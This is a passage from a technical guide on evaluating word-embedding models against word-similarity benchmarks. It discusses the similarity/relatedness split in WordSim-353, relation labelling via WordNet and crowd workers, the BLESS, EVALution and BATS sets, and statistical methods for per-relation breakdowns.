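| Bag of words | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.71) | 0.70 (0.63 to 0.77) | 0.62 (0.53 to 0.69) |
| WordNet links | 0.56 (0.48 to 0.63) | 0.73 (0.65 to 0.79) | 0.38 (0.27 to 0.48) |
| WordNet links and definitions | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.71) | 0.72 (0.64 to 0.78) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

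A reader who saw only the whole-list scores would choose bag of words over context windows, but context windows score higher on the similarity part. The intervals for the two methods overlap in every column, though only slightly for relatedness, so no single gap is very secure. The overall pattern is more convincing than any one gap because the difference changes direction between the similarity and relatedness parts, as expected from the design of the two methods.

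The WordNet methods show the same effect. They score almost equally on the similarity part, but using definitions raises the relatedness score from 0.38 to 0.56. Agirre and colleagues explain that WordNet's links are mostly hierarchical, which suits similarity, while a definition often mentions things that are related to the concept but not similar to it.

Scores in different columns are harder to compare because the columns cover different mixes of pairs. Unrelated pairs make up 29% of the whole list, 51% of the similarity part and 41% of the relatedness part. In the nine-pair example, a larger share of unrelated pairs was enough to raise a score from 0.55 to 0.81. The scores of 0.77 for similarity and 0.46 for relatedness therefore don't by themselves show that context windows capture similarity well and relatedness poorly.

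### The missing comparison

Hill and colleagues have a more basic objection, that neither part tests whether a model distinguishes similarity from association. In the similarity part, the highly rated pairs are both similar and associated, while the low-rated pairs are neither, so a model that captures only association will score well. The relatedness part contains no similar pairs.

Model 1 from the nine-pair example shows how serious this is. The similarity part of that list would contain the three similar pairs and the three random ones, and the relatedness part would contain the three associated pairs and the same three random ones. Model 1 orders both parts perfectly, so it scores 1.0 on each.

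| Model | Whole list | Similarity part | Relatedness part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model 1 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Model 1 scores the same as a perfect model on each of the two parts, although its mistake lowered its score somewhat on the undivided list. Model 2 never makes that mistake, but it scores much lower than Model 1 on the two parts.

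Hill and colleagues describe the low-rated pairs as unassociated, which is slightly too strong given pairs like car and flight. The problem with the similarity part remains, however, because the raters' instructions pointed them largely towards relatedness. A model of association should therefore place car and flight in the middle, about where the raters did.

The ratings in the similarity part also fall into two clumps. Of the 100 similar pairs, 93 have a rating of 5 or more, while every unrelated pair has 5 or less. If the two groups were equal in size and their ratings didn't overlap, a program that could tell which group each pair belonged to, but ordered the pairs at random within each group, would have an average rho of 0.75. Seven similar pairs with low ratings, such as cup and entity (2.15), reduce this to about 0.7 on the real data. Bag of words also scored about 0.7, and context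 windows scored only a little more. A program can therefore get a respectable score on this part by doing little more than separating connected words from unconnected ones.

As a possible fix, Hill and colleagues consider looking for models that do well on the similarity part of WordSim-353 and badly on the relatedness part. This would exclude a model of pure association. It still wouldn't test whether a model gives low scores to associated but dissimilar pairs, because those pairs have high ratings in WordSim-353.

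They also point out that raters agreed only moderately on the similarity part. The average correlation between two raters was 0.667, below the 0.77 that context windows reached, though that comparison is as unfair here as it is for the whole benchmark. They report a correlation of 0.651 between one rater and the average, which is odd because it should be higher than the correlation between two raters.

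### What the division is still good for

The two scores are still informative when read together and compared between models. The correlations in the re-rating experiment, 0.73 on the similarity part and about 0.38 on the relatedness part, are a rough guide to how a model that captured similarity as people do would score. A fairly low score on the relatedness part is therefore not a defect if similarity is the aim.

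The method that follows only WordNet's links has exactly these two scores, 0.73 on the similarity part and 0.38 on the relatedness part. Context windows, at 0.77 and 0.46, come closer to them than bag of words does, at 0.70 and 0.62. This fits the view that WordNet's hierarchy and context windows lean towards similarity, but doesn't prove it, because a model without that lean can also score 0.38 on the relatedness part by ordering the pairs badly.

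The labels are more useful than the two parts that Agirre and colleagues built from them. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, dropped the pairs that belong to both parts and tested whether a model ranks the similar pairs above the related ones. (They describe the dropped pairs as showing both kinds of similarity, but the pairs in both parts are in fact the unrelated ones. Dropping them is right in either case.)

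Their procedure takes the pairs in order from highest to lowest cosine. At each step it records recall, the share of all similar pairs that it has taken so far, and precision, the share of the pairs taken so far that are similar. If a model ranks every similar pair above every associated pair, as Model 2 does in the nine-pair example, precision stays at 1 until all the similar pairs have been taken. Model 1's three highest-cosine pairs are all associated pairs, so its precision and recall are both 0 after three steps.

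This test makes the comparison that the two parts leave out. It also ignores the ratings, so the confusion in WordSim-353's instructions doesn't affect it. Levy and Goldberg used it to compare three versions of word2vec trained on different kinds of context. The curves came out in the order they had predicted, and a second set of word pairs gave a similar trend. The results depend on how the pairs are labeled. For example, a model loses precision if it ranks the pair "bread" and "butter" below the pair "cup" and "coffee", although many people would find that ranking reasonable.

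Researchers still use WordSim-353 both whole and split into similarity and relatedness parts. *One Word Is Not Enough* (2025) tests seven text-embedding models on the whole list, which it describes as a mix of similarity and relatedness. *The Linguistic Structure of Dependency-Conditioned Embeddings* (2026) reports the two parts separately for embeddings that give a word a different vector for each grammatical relation it enters into. Some words have no vector for some relations, so the evaluation includes a grammatical relation if it covers at least half of the pairs in a part. Two grammatical relations may therefore be scored on different halves of the same part, with different shares of unrelated pairs, and that difference alone could produce a gap between their scores.

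## Labelling word pairs by relation

To score each kind of pair separately, an evaluator needs a relation label for every pair. WordSim-353 already has labels, and R Documentation describes a copy for the statistics program R. For most other benchmarks, the evaluator has to look the pairs up in WordNet or have people label them. The evaluator can also use a set built by choosing relations first and then collecting pairs for each, instead of a rated benchmark.

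### Looking pairs up in WordNet

A program can get several labels directly from WordNet's structure. Two words are synonyms if they appear together in any of its synonym sets. One word is a hypernym of another if a chain of category links leads from the second word up to the first, and the number of links gives the distance between them. Cohyponyms sit under the same category, and WordNet has separate links between antonyms and between parts and wholes.

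A WordNet lookup is fast, free and repeatable. Version 3.0 has a large vocabulary, with 155,287 words and phrases according to its *wnstats* page, but the links between them are much less complete. Hill and colleagues found a WordNet relation for only 382 of the 999 pairs in SimLex-999. At most 99 of the other 617 are random pairs, so at least 518 of the 900 associated pairs have no label. WordNet has no link for things that merely go together, so a lookup returns nothing for car and petrol, just as it returns nothing for hole and agreement. An evaluator who relies on WordNet alone can't tell these associated pairs from random ones.

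Some unlabelled pairs have one of the standard relations, but WordNet lacks the link. When Baroni and Lenci (2011) collected parts of objects and animals for *How we BLESSed distributional semantic evaluation*, they found fewer in WordNet than in other resources and took most from elsewhere.

Existing links can also be wrong, or at least odd. Santus, Yung and colleagues (2015), in *EVALution 1.0*, point out that WordNet lists *dog* as a kind of *animal* but also *silly* as a kind of *child*. Lexicographers made these decisions without checking them against other speakers' judgements. Santus, Gladkova and colleagues (2016), in *The CogALex-V Shared Task on the Corpus-Based Identification of Semantic Relations*, note that resources like WordNet are expensive to build, cover few languages and lag behind new vocabulary.

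### Asking people

Human annotators can use labels that WordNet lacks, including association and "no link". The simplest method is to have two careful people label each pair from a fixed list and then compare their choices. Agirre and colleagues did this for WordSim-353, with a kappa of 0.77. Labelling a few hundred pairs this way takes little work. For SimLex-999, two people would have to label about 600 pairs from scratch and check the 382 that WordNet covers.

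For EVALution, Santus and Yung's team put each candidate pair into a sentence such as "X is a kind of Y" or "X can be used as the opposite of Y", so that crowd workers could judge it without knowing any linguistics. Five people rated the truth of each sentence from 1 to 5, and a pair was kept if at least three of them agreed with it. About 13,000 candidates, or some 65,000 judgements, yielded almost 7,500 pairs. The candidates came from WordNet and from ConceptNet, a larger and less tidy database of everyday knowledge, so ordinary speakers did not confirm more than 40% of the links drawn from these two resources. A weakness of the procedure is that each sentence tests only one relation, so the ratings show whether that relation holds but not whether another would fit better.

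In EVALution, workers also tagged each pair with a domain such as "nature" or "emotion", and some applied the tags at random. Baroni and Lenci guarded against careless workers by mixing 1,000 pairs with known answers into a labelling task and discarding the work of people who got them wrong.

Hill and colleagues gave two reasons for not building SimLex-999 around relations. First, category membership can depend on specialist knowledge, come in degrees or be a matter of opinion. Second, any one relation holds for only a small share of all possible word pairs, while people can rate the similarity of any two words.

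A sensible compromise is to take initial labels from WordNet and have people check them and add any that are missing. A language model could do much of this work for less money, but people should still check a sample, because the model may make the same mistakes as the models being tested.

### Ratings differ by relation

Hill and colleagues grouped the 382 labelled pairs by relation and averaged the similarity ratings and free-association scores in each group. Both scales run from 0 to 10. An association score of 2.99 means that about 30% of people who saw the first word answered with the second.

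| WordNet relation | Mean similarity rating | Mean free association |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 7.70 | 1.57 |
| Hypernym, one level up | 6.62 | 1.06 |
| Hypernym, two levels up | 6.19 | 0.67 |
| Hypernym, three levels up | 5.73 | 0.48 |
| Hypernym, four levels up | 5.77 | 0.19 |
| Hypernym, five levels up | 3.76 | 0.14 |
| Cohyponyms | 4.94 | 0.82 |
| Meronyms | 3.93 | 0.89 |
| Antonyms | 1.72 | 2.99 |

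Similarity and association both mostly fall as a category gets further from its member. Antonyms, however, have the strongest association of any relation and the lowest similarity. A model of association would therefore rank antonyms highest, whereas SimLex-999 raters ranked synonyms highest. Cohyponyms and meronyms are about equally associated, but raters scored cohyponyms a full point higher for similarity. Hill and colleagues don't report how many pairs each mean is based on, and the means for the most distant categories may be based on very few.

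Relation type is therefore a confound, a factor that affects the score without being what is being tested. Suppose a list has three synonym pairs, three cohyponym pairs and three antonym pairs, and the ratings don't overlap between relations. A program that puts the three relations in the right order, but orders the pairs within each relation at random, gets an average rho of 0.90. It would do worse on SimLex-999, where ratings vary a good deal within each relation, but relation type alone would still raise its score somewhat.

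Some of that credit is fair, since synonyms really are more similar than antonyms. The trouble is that rho mixes it with credit for finer judgements, such as how close two particular synonyms are. Baroni and Lenci make the same complaint about WordSim-353. They looked at the 174 pairs with ratings above the median and counted the labels:

| Relation | Pairs in the upper half of WordSim-353 |
|---|---|
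| Topically related, none of the others | 92 |
| Cohyponyms | 30 |
| Category and member | 28 |
| Synonyms | 17 |
| Part and whole | 6 |
| Identical words | 1 |

Pairs rated near the median included poor synonyms (monk/brother), distant cohyponyms (skin/eye) and words that occur together in phrases (family/planning). A middling rating can therefore mean either a weak example of a close relation or an ordinary example of a loose one.

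The confound also affects comparisons between parts of a benchmark. If the adjective pairs on a list include more antonyms than the noun pairs, a model that handles antonyms badly will look bad at adjectives.

### Pairs that are hard to label

**Cohyponyms.** Whether two words count as cohyponyms depends on how broad a category the labeller accepts, since any two things share a category if it is broad enough. Baroni and Lenci allow the category to be narrow or broad. In the Hugging Face copy of their BLESS set, goat and beaver are cohyponyms, and so are whale and carp, although a whale is a mammal and a carp is a fish. Jana, Varimalla and Goyal (2020), in *Using Distributional Thesaurus Embedding for Co-hyponymy Detection*, tested their program on a set derived from BLESS in which screw and screwdriver are also cohyponyms. The program rejected that pair and was marked wrong, but many people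 would call the pair associated.

It is also unclear how similar cohyponyms should be. Baroni and Lenci expect a word to be closer to its cohyponyms than to its hypernyms, because in a taxonomy a cat is more like a dog than like an animal in general. SimLex-999 raters gave cohyponyms 4.94 and direct hypernyms 6.62, probably because the instructions told them to think of synonyms, and a category name can often stand in for its member. For pairs such as knife and fork, the rating also depends on the rater's point of view. A labeller can't remove this ambiguity, but can record the shared category along with the label, so that an evaluator can separate pairs that share "cutlery" from pairs that share only "animal".

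Words can have several senses, so a lookup that accepts any sense will find relations that few readers have in mind. In WordNet, nouns have 1.24 senses on average and verbs 2.17. Among words with more than one sense, the averages are 2.79 for nouns and 3.57 for verbs. *Monk* and *brother* are synonyms only in an unusual sense of *brother*, and *fire* and *shoot* are synonyms only as verbs. EVALution lists *compact* as a kind of *car*, which makes sense only if *compact* is read as a noun.

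Hill and colleagues reduced the problem of ambiguous words by excluding those used as their most common part of speech less than 75% of the time. They also argue that the second word of a pair usually shows which meaning of the first is intended, so there is reason to label the pair by its two closest senses. This works well for *fire* and *shoot* but less well for *brother* and *monk*.

Some word pairs have more than one relation. *Hot* and *warm*, for example, can be synonyms or antonyms, depending on the context. Santus and Yung's team mention this pair and concede that no real set of labels gives every pair exactly one relation. Their own labels also overlap. They list *arm* and *hand* under possession because an arm has a hand, but a hand is also part of an arm. Labellers can settle the easy cases by ranking the relations. For example, they might use "association" only when nothing else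 fits, so that *car* and *bike* are labelled cohyponyms. For a pair like *hot* and *warm*, it is better to record both labels or leave the pair out.

**Distance in the hierarchy.** A single label for hypernymy covers pairs with mean ratings from 6.62 down to 3.76, so it helps to record how far apart the two words are in WordNet. Grouping hypernyms into near and distant ones is about as much precision as the hierarchy supports, because its levels are not equal steps. Dogs and cats are equally animals, but *dog* is two links below *animal*, by way of *domestic animal*, while *cat* is seven links below it, by way of *feline*, *carnivore* and four more categories.

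### Sets built by relation

BLESS, EVALution and BATS label word pairs by relation but don't include similarity ratings. Evaluators therefore compare a model's cosine similarities across relation types instead of correlating them with human judgements.

| Set | Size | Relations | Missing | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLESS (2011) | 26,554 pairs around 200 nouns | Cohyponymy, hypernymy, meronymy, attributes, events | Synonymy, antonymy | About 12,000, matched for frequency |
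| EVALution (2015) | Almost 7,500 pairs | Hypernymy, antonymy, synonymy, meronymy, attributes, possession, entailment | Cohyponymy | None in the original |
| BATS (2016) | 2,000 pairs, of which 500 are for word-meaning relations | Hypernymy, meronymy, synonymy, antonymy | Cohyponymy | None in the original |

**BLESS** starts from 200 concrete nouns in 17 classes, half living and half non-living. Baroni and Lenci avoided ambiguous nouns and attached several words to each noun for every relation. *Alligator*, for instance, has *lizard* as a cohyponym, *animal* as a hypernym, *mouth* as a part, *aquatic* as an attribute and *swim* as an event. On average a noun has 17 cohyponyms, 7 hypernyms and 15 parts, so a model can match *robin* with a hypernym whether it scores technical words like *passerine* or everyday words like *bird* higher.

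Baroni and Lenci left out synonyms because they could not find convincing ones for 200 concrete nouns. They define parts very broadly, including materials (table/wood) and members (hospital/patient). In the Hugging Face copy, color is also labelled as a part of butterfly.

For each related word, Baroni and Lenci also drew a random word with the same part of speech and a similar frequency, so that a difference between related and random pairs would not simply reflect how common the words are. At least two crowd workers judged each of about 15,000 random pairs, and Baroni and Lenci kept the roughly 12,000 that every worker called unrelated. At least one worker saw a link in the other fifth, so evaluators who draw random pairs without checking them should expect some to be related.

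Other researchers have built smaller, overlapping sets from BLESS. Jana and colleagues tested their method for detecting cohyponyms on three sets and found that 45.7% of the pairs in one also appear in another. Good results on all three therefore support the method less than good results on three independent sets would.

**EVALution** has 1,880 hypernym pairs, 1,600 antonym pairs, 1,086 synonym pairs and 1,003 part-whole pairs, plus smaller or less relevant groups. It includes only words that occur in at least three relations. Because the same words appear under several labels, a difference in results between two relations is less likely to come from their vocabulary.

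The organisers of the CogALex-V shared task, a 2016 competition for programs that identify relations between words, added random pairs to EVALution, which had none. They took 747 words from the set and swapped their partners around. Two annotators then removed any new pair that happened to be synonyms, antonyms, category and member, or part and whole. They kept associated pairs, so coffee/cup and brick/build can appear under the label "random". This is reasonable for a competition about those four relations, but in a test of similarity against association, the label would group associated but dissimilar pairs with pairs like accident/fish.

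**BATS**, the Bigger Analogy Test Set, is a collection for testing analogies such as "*sofa* is to *couch* as ...". Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, put together 40 relations with 50 pairs each. Ten of the relations concern word meaning, and they are finer than in the other two sets:

| Relation | Subtypes in BATS, with examples |
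|---|---|
| Hypernymy | Animals (cat/feline), other things (plum/fruit), and a group that runs from category to member (color/white) |
| Meronymy | Substance (sea/water), member (player/team), part (car/engine) |
| Synonymy | Exact (sofa/couch), differing in intensity (cry/scream) |
| Antonymy | Gradable (clean/dirty), binary (up/down) |

The other thirty cover grammatical forms, such as *student* and *students*, and facts about the world. A few of the facts, such as fox/den and blood/red, are effectively associations, though they aren't labelled that way.

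BATS combines data from an earlier competition with additional similar words, about 15% of them from BLESS and EVALution. It accepts more than one right answer for a word, so both *mammal* and *canine* count as hypernyms of *dog*. The BATS paper does not claim that its labels are fully consistent.

BATS did not come with random pairs. In *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026) doubled the set to 100 pairs per relation and made their own unrelated pairs. They combined every first word in a relation with every second word and treated any combination not listed as related as unrelated. This method needs no extra labelling and gives an average of about 64,000 unrelated pairs for each word-meaning relation. But "unrelated" here means only that the pair is not on the list for that relation. In the hypernym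 group for animals, the method could pair *cat* with *canine*, even though the two words are related in meaning. It also labels as unrelated any correct pair that the compilers overlooked.

None of the three sets covers synonyms, antonyms and cohyponyms together, so an evaluator who wants all of them has to combine sets. BLESS and EVALution are fairly easy to combine because EVALution excludes every pair already in BLESS. However, combining them brings back a confound, because all the cohyponyms would come from BLESS's concrete, unambiguous nouns, while the synonyms and antonyms would come from EVALution's mixture of nouns, verbs and adjectives. A difference between a model's cosines for cohyponyms and for synonyms could then reflect the kind of word as much as the relation.

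## Computing and reading a per-relation breakdown

Once every word pair has a relation label, an evaluator needs only a table with one row per pair that lists the label, the gold rating and the model's cosine similarity. Steps 1 to 3 below work on any benchmark with ratings. Step 4 also needs a measure of association strength, and step 5 is for sets such as BLESS that have no ratings.

### Step 1: mean cosine and mean rating for each relation

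The evaluator averages the cosines and the human ratings within each relation, then checks whether both sets of means rank the relations in the same order. In SimLex-999, people rated antonyms far below synonyms, so a model with similar mean cosines for the two is scoring opposites as if they were similar.

The size of a mean cosine is harder to interpret than the order of the means, because unrelated words don't score zero in every model. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) compares all pairs of about 80,000 WordNet words and finds that several embeddings from large language models, including LLaMA and OpenELM, give random pairs a higher average cosine than older embeddings do. A mean of 0.6 could therefore indicate closely related words in one model and unrelated words in another.

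Using random pairs as a baseline, the evaluator subtracts their mean cosine from each relation's mean cosine and divides by the standard deviation of the random pairs' cosines. Suppose random pairs have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in one model, and a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 in another. A relation with a mean of 0.65 in the first model and 0.25 in the second is two standard deviations above the random mean in both.

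*Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs* (2026) reports cosine similarities between dictionary definitions, computed with a multilingual text-embedding model. The median was 0.84 for antonyms, 0.82 for hypernyms and 0.81 for wholes and their parts. These values barely separate the relations, and a reader can't tell from them alone whether 0.81 is high for this model.

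Step 1 also tests only the cosine, which may miss what the model represents in other ways. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026), the cosines of synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in the first layer of the open language model Pythia and not at all in later layers. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still pick out antonyms. So if two relations have equal mean cosines, the cosine is a poor guide to the relation, but the model may still have learned it.

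### Step 2: rho inside each relation

Computing rho separately for each relation shows whether a model can make finer judgements, such as which of two synonym pairs is closer. Gerz, Vulić and colleagues (2016) did this in *SimVerb-3500* for 3,500 verb pairs, using relation labels from WordNet and human ratings collected under the SimLex-999 instructions. The table shows three of the models they tested. Paragram vectors are tuned on a paraphrase database, and Paragram+CF refines them further with linguistic constraints.

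| Model | Whole set (3,500 pairs) | Hypernymy (800) | Synonymy (306) | No relation (373) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.348 | 0.338 | 0.273 | 0.292 |
| Paragram | 0.540 | 0.439 | 0.356 | 0.254 |
| Paragram+CF | 0.628 | 0.475 | 0.417 | 0.250 |

Paragram+CF leads word2vec by 0.28 on the whole set, but by only about 0.14 within hypernymy and within synonymy. It is slightly behind on pairs with no relation. Much of its lead probably comes from putting different relations in the right order, although the table leaves out more than half of the pairs, including all the antonyms.

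Step 2 can't confirm that explanation because it only compares pairs within the same relation. A model could rank every antonym pair above every synonym pair and still get a perfect rho within each relation.

### Step 3: comparisons between relations

If one relation has *a* word pairs and another has *b*, there are *a* × *b* comparisons between a pair from the first and a pair from the second. The evaluator excludes comparisons with tied gold ratings and reports the share of the rest in which the pair with the higher cosine also has the higher gold rating. A model that guesses at random scores about 50%.

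The comparison evaluates a model against the ratings, not the relation labels, so a model gets credit for scoring a poor synonym pair below a close cohyponym pair if the raters did the same. Levy and Goldberg's test uses only the labels.

Here are steps 1 to 3 for the nine-pair example. It has only ranks, so mean ranks stand in for mean ratings and cosines.

| Measure | Pairs | People | Model 1 | Model 2 |
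|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rank | Similar | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| | Associated | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| | Random | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rho inside the group | Similar | | 1 | −1 |
| | Associated | | 1 | −1 |
| | Random | | 1 | −1 |
| Comparisons ordered as people do | Similar and associated | | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| | Similar and random | | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| | Associated and random | | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

Each model passes the tests that the other fails, and the breakdown identifies both faults.

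If the evaluator pooled all 36 comparisons, including those within groups, both models would get 27 right. Their rho values differ (0.55 and 0.80) only because Model 1's mistakes move pairs further from their correct ranks, and rho squares those distances. For a test of similarity, the row for similar and associated pairs is the one to look at first.

Step 3 does not measure how badly a model misorders two pairs. Also, comparisons with random pairs are easy, so a 95% share on them is not very informative.

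### Step 4: the most strongly associated pairs

Hill and colleagues computed rho on the 333 pairs in SimLex-999 with the highest free-association scores. Word2vec's rho fell from 0.414 on the full set to 0.26 on this subset. The subset's similarity ratings still ranged widely, from 0.23 for *shrink* and *grow* to 9.80 for *vanish* and *disappear*. This calculation needs no relation labels, which is useful because WordNet leaves most of the pairs unlabelled.

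Some of the drop from 0.414 to 0.26 may instead come from the subset having none of the full set's 99 random pairs, which are easy to rank at the bottom. It would be fairer to compare the 333 pairs with the other 567 associated pairs.

Step 4 also doesn't show which relation causes a low score. Antonyms have the strongest free association of any labelled relation, so the score may reflect poor handling of opposites more than of pairs like car and petrol. Running step 3 on the same subset would help tell the two cases apart.

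### Step 5: standardised cosines for sets without ratings

Baroni and Lenci compared the relations in BLESS with each other. For each of the 200 nouns, they took the highest cosine between the noun and its words in each of eight groups: the five relations, plus random nouns, adjectives and verbs. They then converted each noun's eight scores to z-scores.

Standardising removes differences between the nouns in the overall level of their scores. A common noun may have many close neighbours and therefore high cosines with everything. If one noun's eight scores run from 0.5 to 0.9 and another's from 0.1 to 0.5 with the same spacing, both get the same standardised scores. Each relation then has 200 scores. Baroni and Lenci plotted these and compared the relations with Tukey's honestly significant difference test, a relative of the t-test that adjusts for the number of comparisons.

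Taking the highest cosine favours relations with many words, since a larger group has more chances to contain a high score. When Baroni and Lenci replaced the cosines with random numbers to check this, random nouns, with about 33 words per target, scored highest, followed by cohyponyms, with about 17. The real models produced quite different patterns, so group size didn't explain their results. An evaluator could avoid the problem by drawing the same number of words for each relation.

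This method shows which relations a model scores highest, but not whether it should score them highest. Baroni and Lenci decline to call a model better because it puts cohyponyms closest. The scores are also relative. Each noun's eight scores add up to zero, so a high score for cohyponyms lowers the others, and adding or removing a relation changes all of them.

### Narrow ranges of ratings

Gerz and colleagues left antonyms out of their results for step 2. They explain that every antonym pair should have a very low rating, so the order among antonyms is arbitrary. They see a similar but much weaker effect among synonyms with high ratings.

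More generally, rho falls when the ratings inside a relation cover a narrow range, even if the model's errors stay the same size. Suppose a model correlates with the ratings at *r* on a full list, and the ratings in one relation have *u* times the standard deviation of the full list. The expected correlation inside that relation is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A model with r = 0.60 drops to 0.35 in a relation with half the spread, and to 0.18 in one with a quarter of it. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, and assumes that the ratings follow the model's scores in a straight line, so for rho it is a rough guide.)

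A gap between two relations in the step 2 results may therefore reflect only a difference in the spread of their ratings. Paragram scores 0.439 on hypernyms and 0.254 on verbs with no relation, but this doesn't show that it represents hypernyms better. Comparing two models within one relation is safer, because both are scored against the same ratings. An evaluator who needs to compare relations should report the standard deviation of the ratings beside each rho, or sample pairs from the relation with the wider spread so that the spread of their ratings matches that of the other relation.

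### Small groups

A breakdown divides a benchmark into small groups, and rho is imprecise when there are few pairs. The usual 95% interval comes from transforming rho to

z = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

then adding and subtracting 1.96/√(n − 3), and transforming the two results back. For a rho of 0.40 this gives:

| Pairs | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.05 to 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.22 to 0.55 |
| 300 | 0.30 to 0.49 |
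| 999 | 0.35 to 0.45 |

Thirty pairs can be too few to distinguish almost no relationship from quite a strong one. Agirre and colleagues collected published results on a set of 30 pairs taken from RG-65. One method with a rho of 0.62 had a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.81, which includes the scores of several methods that looked much better. They were surprised that most earlier papers gave no intervals.

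Even a few hundred pairs may be too few for a reliable comparison between relations. By the formula, Paragram's score of 0.356 for synonyms has an interval of 0.25 to 0.45, and its score of 0.439 for hypernyms has an interval of 0.38 to 0.49. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the scores may be due to chance.

Bootstrap intervals are a more flexible alternative that works for every measure in the breakdown. The evaluator draws *n* pairs at random from the *n* pairs in a relation, allowing repeats, and recomputes the measure. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. To compare two models, the evaluator uses the same draws for both and computes an interval for the difference between their results.

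Step 3 must draw word pairs, not comparisons. Twenty synonym pairs and twenty antonym pairs give 400 comparisons but only 40 independent items. One unusual pair affects 20 comparisons, so an interval that treats all 400 as independent would be far too narrow.

Gerz and colleagues had the same problem when they compared their 3,500 pairs with the 222 verb pairs in SimLex-999. Scores on subsets of 222 pairs varied by up to 0.05 depending on the selection, even with tenfold cross-validation, so they averaged over ten repetitions with new subsets. The averages were very close to the scores on the full set. Paragram+CF, for instance, averaged 0.625 on the subsets and scored 0.628 on the full set, but it scored 0.727 on the SimLex-999 verbs. Small samples therefore make rho vary more without systematically lowering it, so the difference of 0.1 between the two benchmarks must come largely from the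 pairs themselves.

Steiger's test can also compare two models tested on the same pairs, and it accounts for the correlation between their scores. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) recommend it in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*. They note that researchers had consistently left out significance tests, and that many reported improvements on small sets turned out not to be statistically significant.

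### Frequency, part of speech, concreteness and word sense

Relations also differ in the kinds of words they contain, which can create a gap between their scores that the relations themselves don't cause. In BLESS, hypernyms occur about 138,000 times on average in the reference text, and cohyponyms about 37,000 times. If a model gives common words lower cosines, hypernyms will look less similar than they should.

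In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found this tendency in BERT, a 2018 language model that gives a word a different vector in each sentence. They started with 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word, which experts had labelled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. Among pairs with the same label, the cosine between the word's two vectors fell as the word's frequency in BERT's training text rose. The effect remained after they allowed for the word's number of senses, its part of speech and whether it had the same form in both sentences. In the tenth of pairs with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, but a cut-off on the cosine put only 25% in that group.

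Their other data set is closer to a word-similarity benchmark because it includes pairs of different words, each shown in a sentence, with human ratings from 1 to 10. For these pairs, frequency alone explained 6% of the variation in cosine. Its effect was still negative and significant after controlling for the human rating. An effect of this size could produce a small gap between two relations, but probably not a large one.

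The cause is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues point to the wider spread of a common word's vectors across sentences. *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by L2 Norm Discounting* (2023) instead proposes that frequent words have longer vectors, which lower the cosine because its formula divides by length.

Static embeddings can have a different bias. Faruqui and colleagues describe evidence that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings justify. Evaluators therefore can't apply a standard correction for frequency and have to measure its effect in each model.

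Part of speech can matter even more. One of Baroni and Lenci's models counted all neighbouring words, including function words such as *the* and *of*. It placed random nouns as close to the target nouns as hypernyms and parts, and random adjectives closer than verbs for events that involve the target. Its scores reflected grammar, since nouns and adjectives both follow words like *the*. Without the random words for comparison, its high scores for hypernyms would have looked like knowledge of categories.

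The concreteness of the word pairs can change which model looks better. In Hill and colleagues' tests, word2vec beat two simpler models built from co-occurrence counts on adjectives, nouns and verbs, but it did worse than both on the most concrete quarter of the pairs. A relation whose pairs are mostly concrete nouns would therefore favour the simpler models, regardless of the relation type.

Ambiguous words can lower a model's score because a benchmark rating usually reflects only one sense. Faruqui and colleagues point out that *bank* and *money* have a rating of 8.5 in WordSim-353, which penalises a model whose vector for *bank* is closer to the river sense. Gerz and colleagues found that all their models did worse on verbs with more senses, and that models trained only on text also did much worse on rare verbs. Disagreement among the raters hardly changed with a verb's frequency or number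 of senses, so the difficulty seems to lie with the models.

An evaluator can address these rival explanations by matching each synonym pair with a cohyponym pair that has the same part of speech and similar frequency, concreteness and number of senses, then repeating steps 1 to 3 on the matched pairs only. Frequencies can come from any large text collection, the number of senses from WordNet, and concreteness ratings from the free-association norms, which include them for most words. However, matching discards pairs, which widens the intervals.

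Regression keeps all the pairs. The evaluator predicts the cosine from several factors at once:

cosine = b₀ + b₁ × relation + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × senses + b₄ × part of speech + b₅ × concreteness + b₆ × gold rating

With synonyms as the reference, each other relation gets its own value of b₁. A positive value for antonyms means the model scores them higher than synonyms with the same rating, frequency and so on, which is direct evidence that it overrates antonyms relative to synonyms. If b₁ is clearly different from zero when the other factors are left out but close to zero when they are included, the relation probably didn't cause the gap.

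Neither matching nor regression works if the relations don't overlap in properties such as concreteness and part of speech. When every cohyponym is a concrete noun from BLESS and the synonyms are mostly abstract verbs, there is nothing to match, and the regression has to extrapolate the model's scores for abstract cohyponyms. The evaluator then needs different pairs.

### Chance findings from many comparisons

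Seven relation types give 21 pairwise comparisons. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, testing at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false positive 66% of the time. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) gives a figure of 99.4% for 100 tests.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, N. Holm's procedure gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/N, the next with 0.05/(N − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. For example, four tests with p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.04 are all significant at 0.05 without correction. With Bonferroni, only the first is significant, because the limit for every test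 is 0.0125. With Holm, the first two are significant, and the procedure stops at 0.03 because the limit there is 0.025.

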